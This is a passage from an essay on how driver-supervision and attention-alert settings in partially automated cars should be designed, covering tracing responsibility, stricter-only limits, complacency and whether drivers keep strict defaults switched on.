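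Tracking also doesn't mean that a car must do what its driver prefers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the relevant reasons may belong to designers or lawmakers, and that people can disagree about whose reasons count. A pedestrian's interest in not being hit seems at least as relevant as a driver's wish for fewer chimes. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree. On that view, a car that let a cautious driver tighten the limit would track that driver's reasons better, and it would track everyone else's no less well.

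Under tracing, a person can be responsible for a crash because of a choice they made earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of impact, but is still responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Someone who picks a loose supervision setting while alert, and crashes while distracted a month later, could be responsible in the same way.

This works only if the driver could have understood the choice. If the menu option is labeled only "relaxed", responsibility falls on the people who designed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must make it reasonably easy for users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do. A better menu could show that at 75 mph the car travels 550 feet in five seconds and 880 feet in eight, and that it may not brake for a stopped vehicle at that speed. Drivers need this information because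 feeling in control can mislead them. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, people who reacted later tended to feel more in control.

### Stricter but not looser

A manufacturer could set a minimum and let drivers make supervision stricter, for example by choosing an alert after three seconds instead of five. This would suit people who, like the NTSB's chair, know that they get distracted, and it wouldn't add to anyone else's risk. But careless drivers are unlikely to choose a stricter setting, so other road users would still depend on the minimum.

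The car could also suggest a stricter setting, perhaps late in a long drive, and let the driver approve it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes this kind of shared authority, in which the person and the computer can each propose changes for the other to approve. If the driver declined, the minimum would still apply.

The minimum could also tighten in dangerous conditions. Bailey and colleagues note that triggers based on events ignore how well the person is doing. Such triggers also depend on the car detecting the event. Cars can easily detect night, when both Ford crashes happened, but work zones are harder. Ford's map still had the old speed limit for the work zone in Philadelphia, and Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed lanes.

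With a five-second limit, a car going 75 mph travels 550 feet before an alert. Cutting the limit to three seconds at night would reduce that distance to 330 feet. This would be a big improvement for long looks away, but it wouldn't catch repeated short looks like the San Antonio driver's.

Some people would rather let drivers earn looser supervision through a good record, as Elon Musk once proposed for those with over 10,000 miles on FSD. But the monitor produces that record, so a bad monitor could end up rewarding the drivers it fails to catch. Ford's software, for example, classified both drivers as attentive for the last five seconds before they crashed.

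Complacency is another problem. In Bailey and colleagues' space-bar experiment, students watching a less reliable system caught 90.9% of its failures, while those watching a more reliable one caught 79.6%. Drivers may therefore need reminders most after a long run without trouble. It makes more sense to use a driver's record to take privileges away, as Tesla does when it suspends drivers, because a mistake would then inconvenience an attentive driver rather than endanger someone else.

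### Will drivers leave strict settings on?

A strict default protects people only if drivers leave it on. Emergency braking, which reset to on at every start, was on in both Fords, but the NTSB concluded that the Philadelphia driver had left the optional speed assistance off.

Two drivers are far too few to show that resetting a feature at every start works. The features also differ in how much they bother people. A driver may go months without noticing emergency braking, but speed assistance can slow them down on every trip. Defaults can make driving less safe, as when Tesla left part of a recall remedy switched off.

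The accuracy of the camera probably matters more for attention alerts than the strictness of the rule. Based on the alert rates that Seeing Machines summarised, a driver would get roughly one alert in every two half-hour commutes from an accurate system, and three from a system that counts mirror checks as distraction.

If drivers have to go through a menu at every start to switch the alerts off, many won't bother just to avoid one chime every other trip. They are more likely to bother if they hear chimes on most trips and many are false alarms. Letting drivers loosen the limit would reduce the irritation, but a better camera would too, without giving them more time to look away.

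This is only arithmetic, and people's actual irritation may differ. The EU's new distraction warning, which turns back on every time the car starts, could be a much better test. If manufacturers published how often drivers switch it off and how often they do so right after a false alert, regulators could see whether drivers leave a strict default in place.
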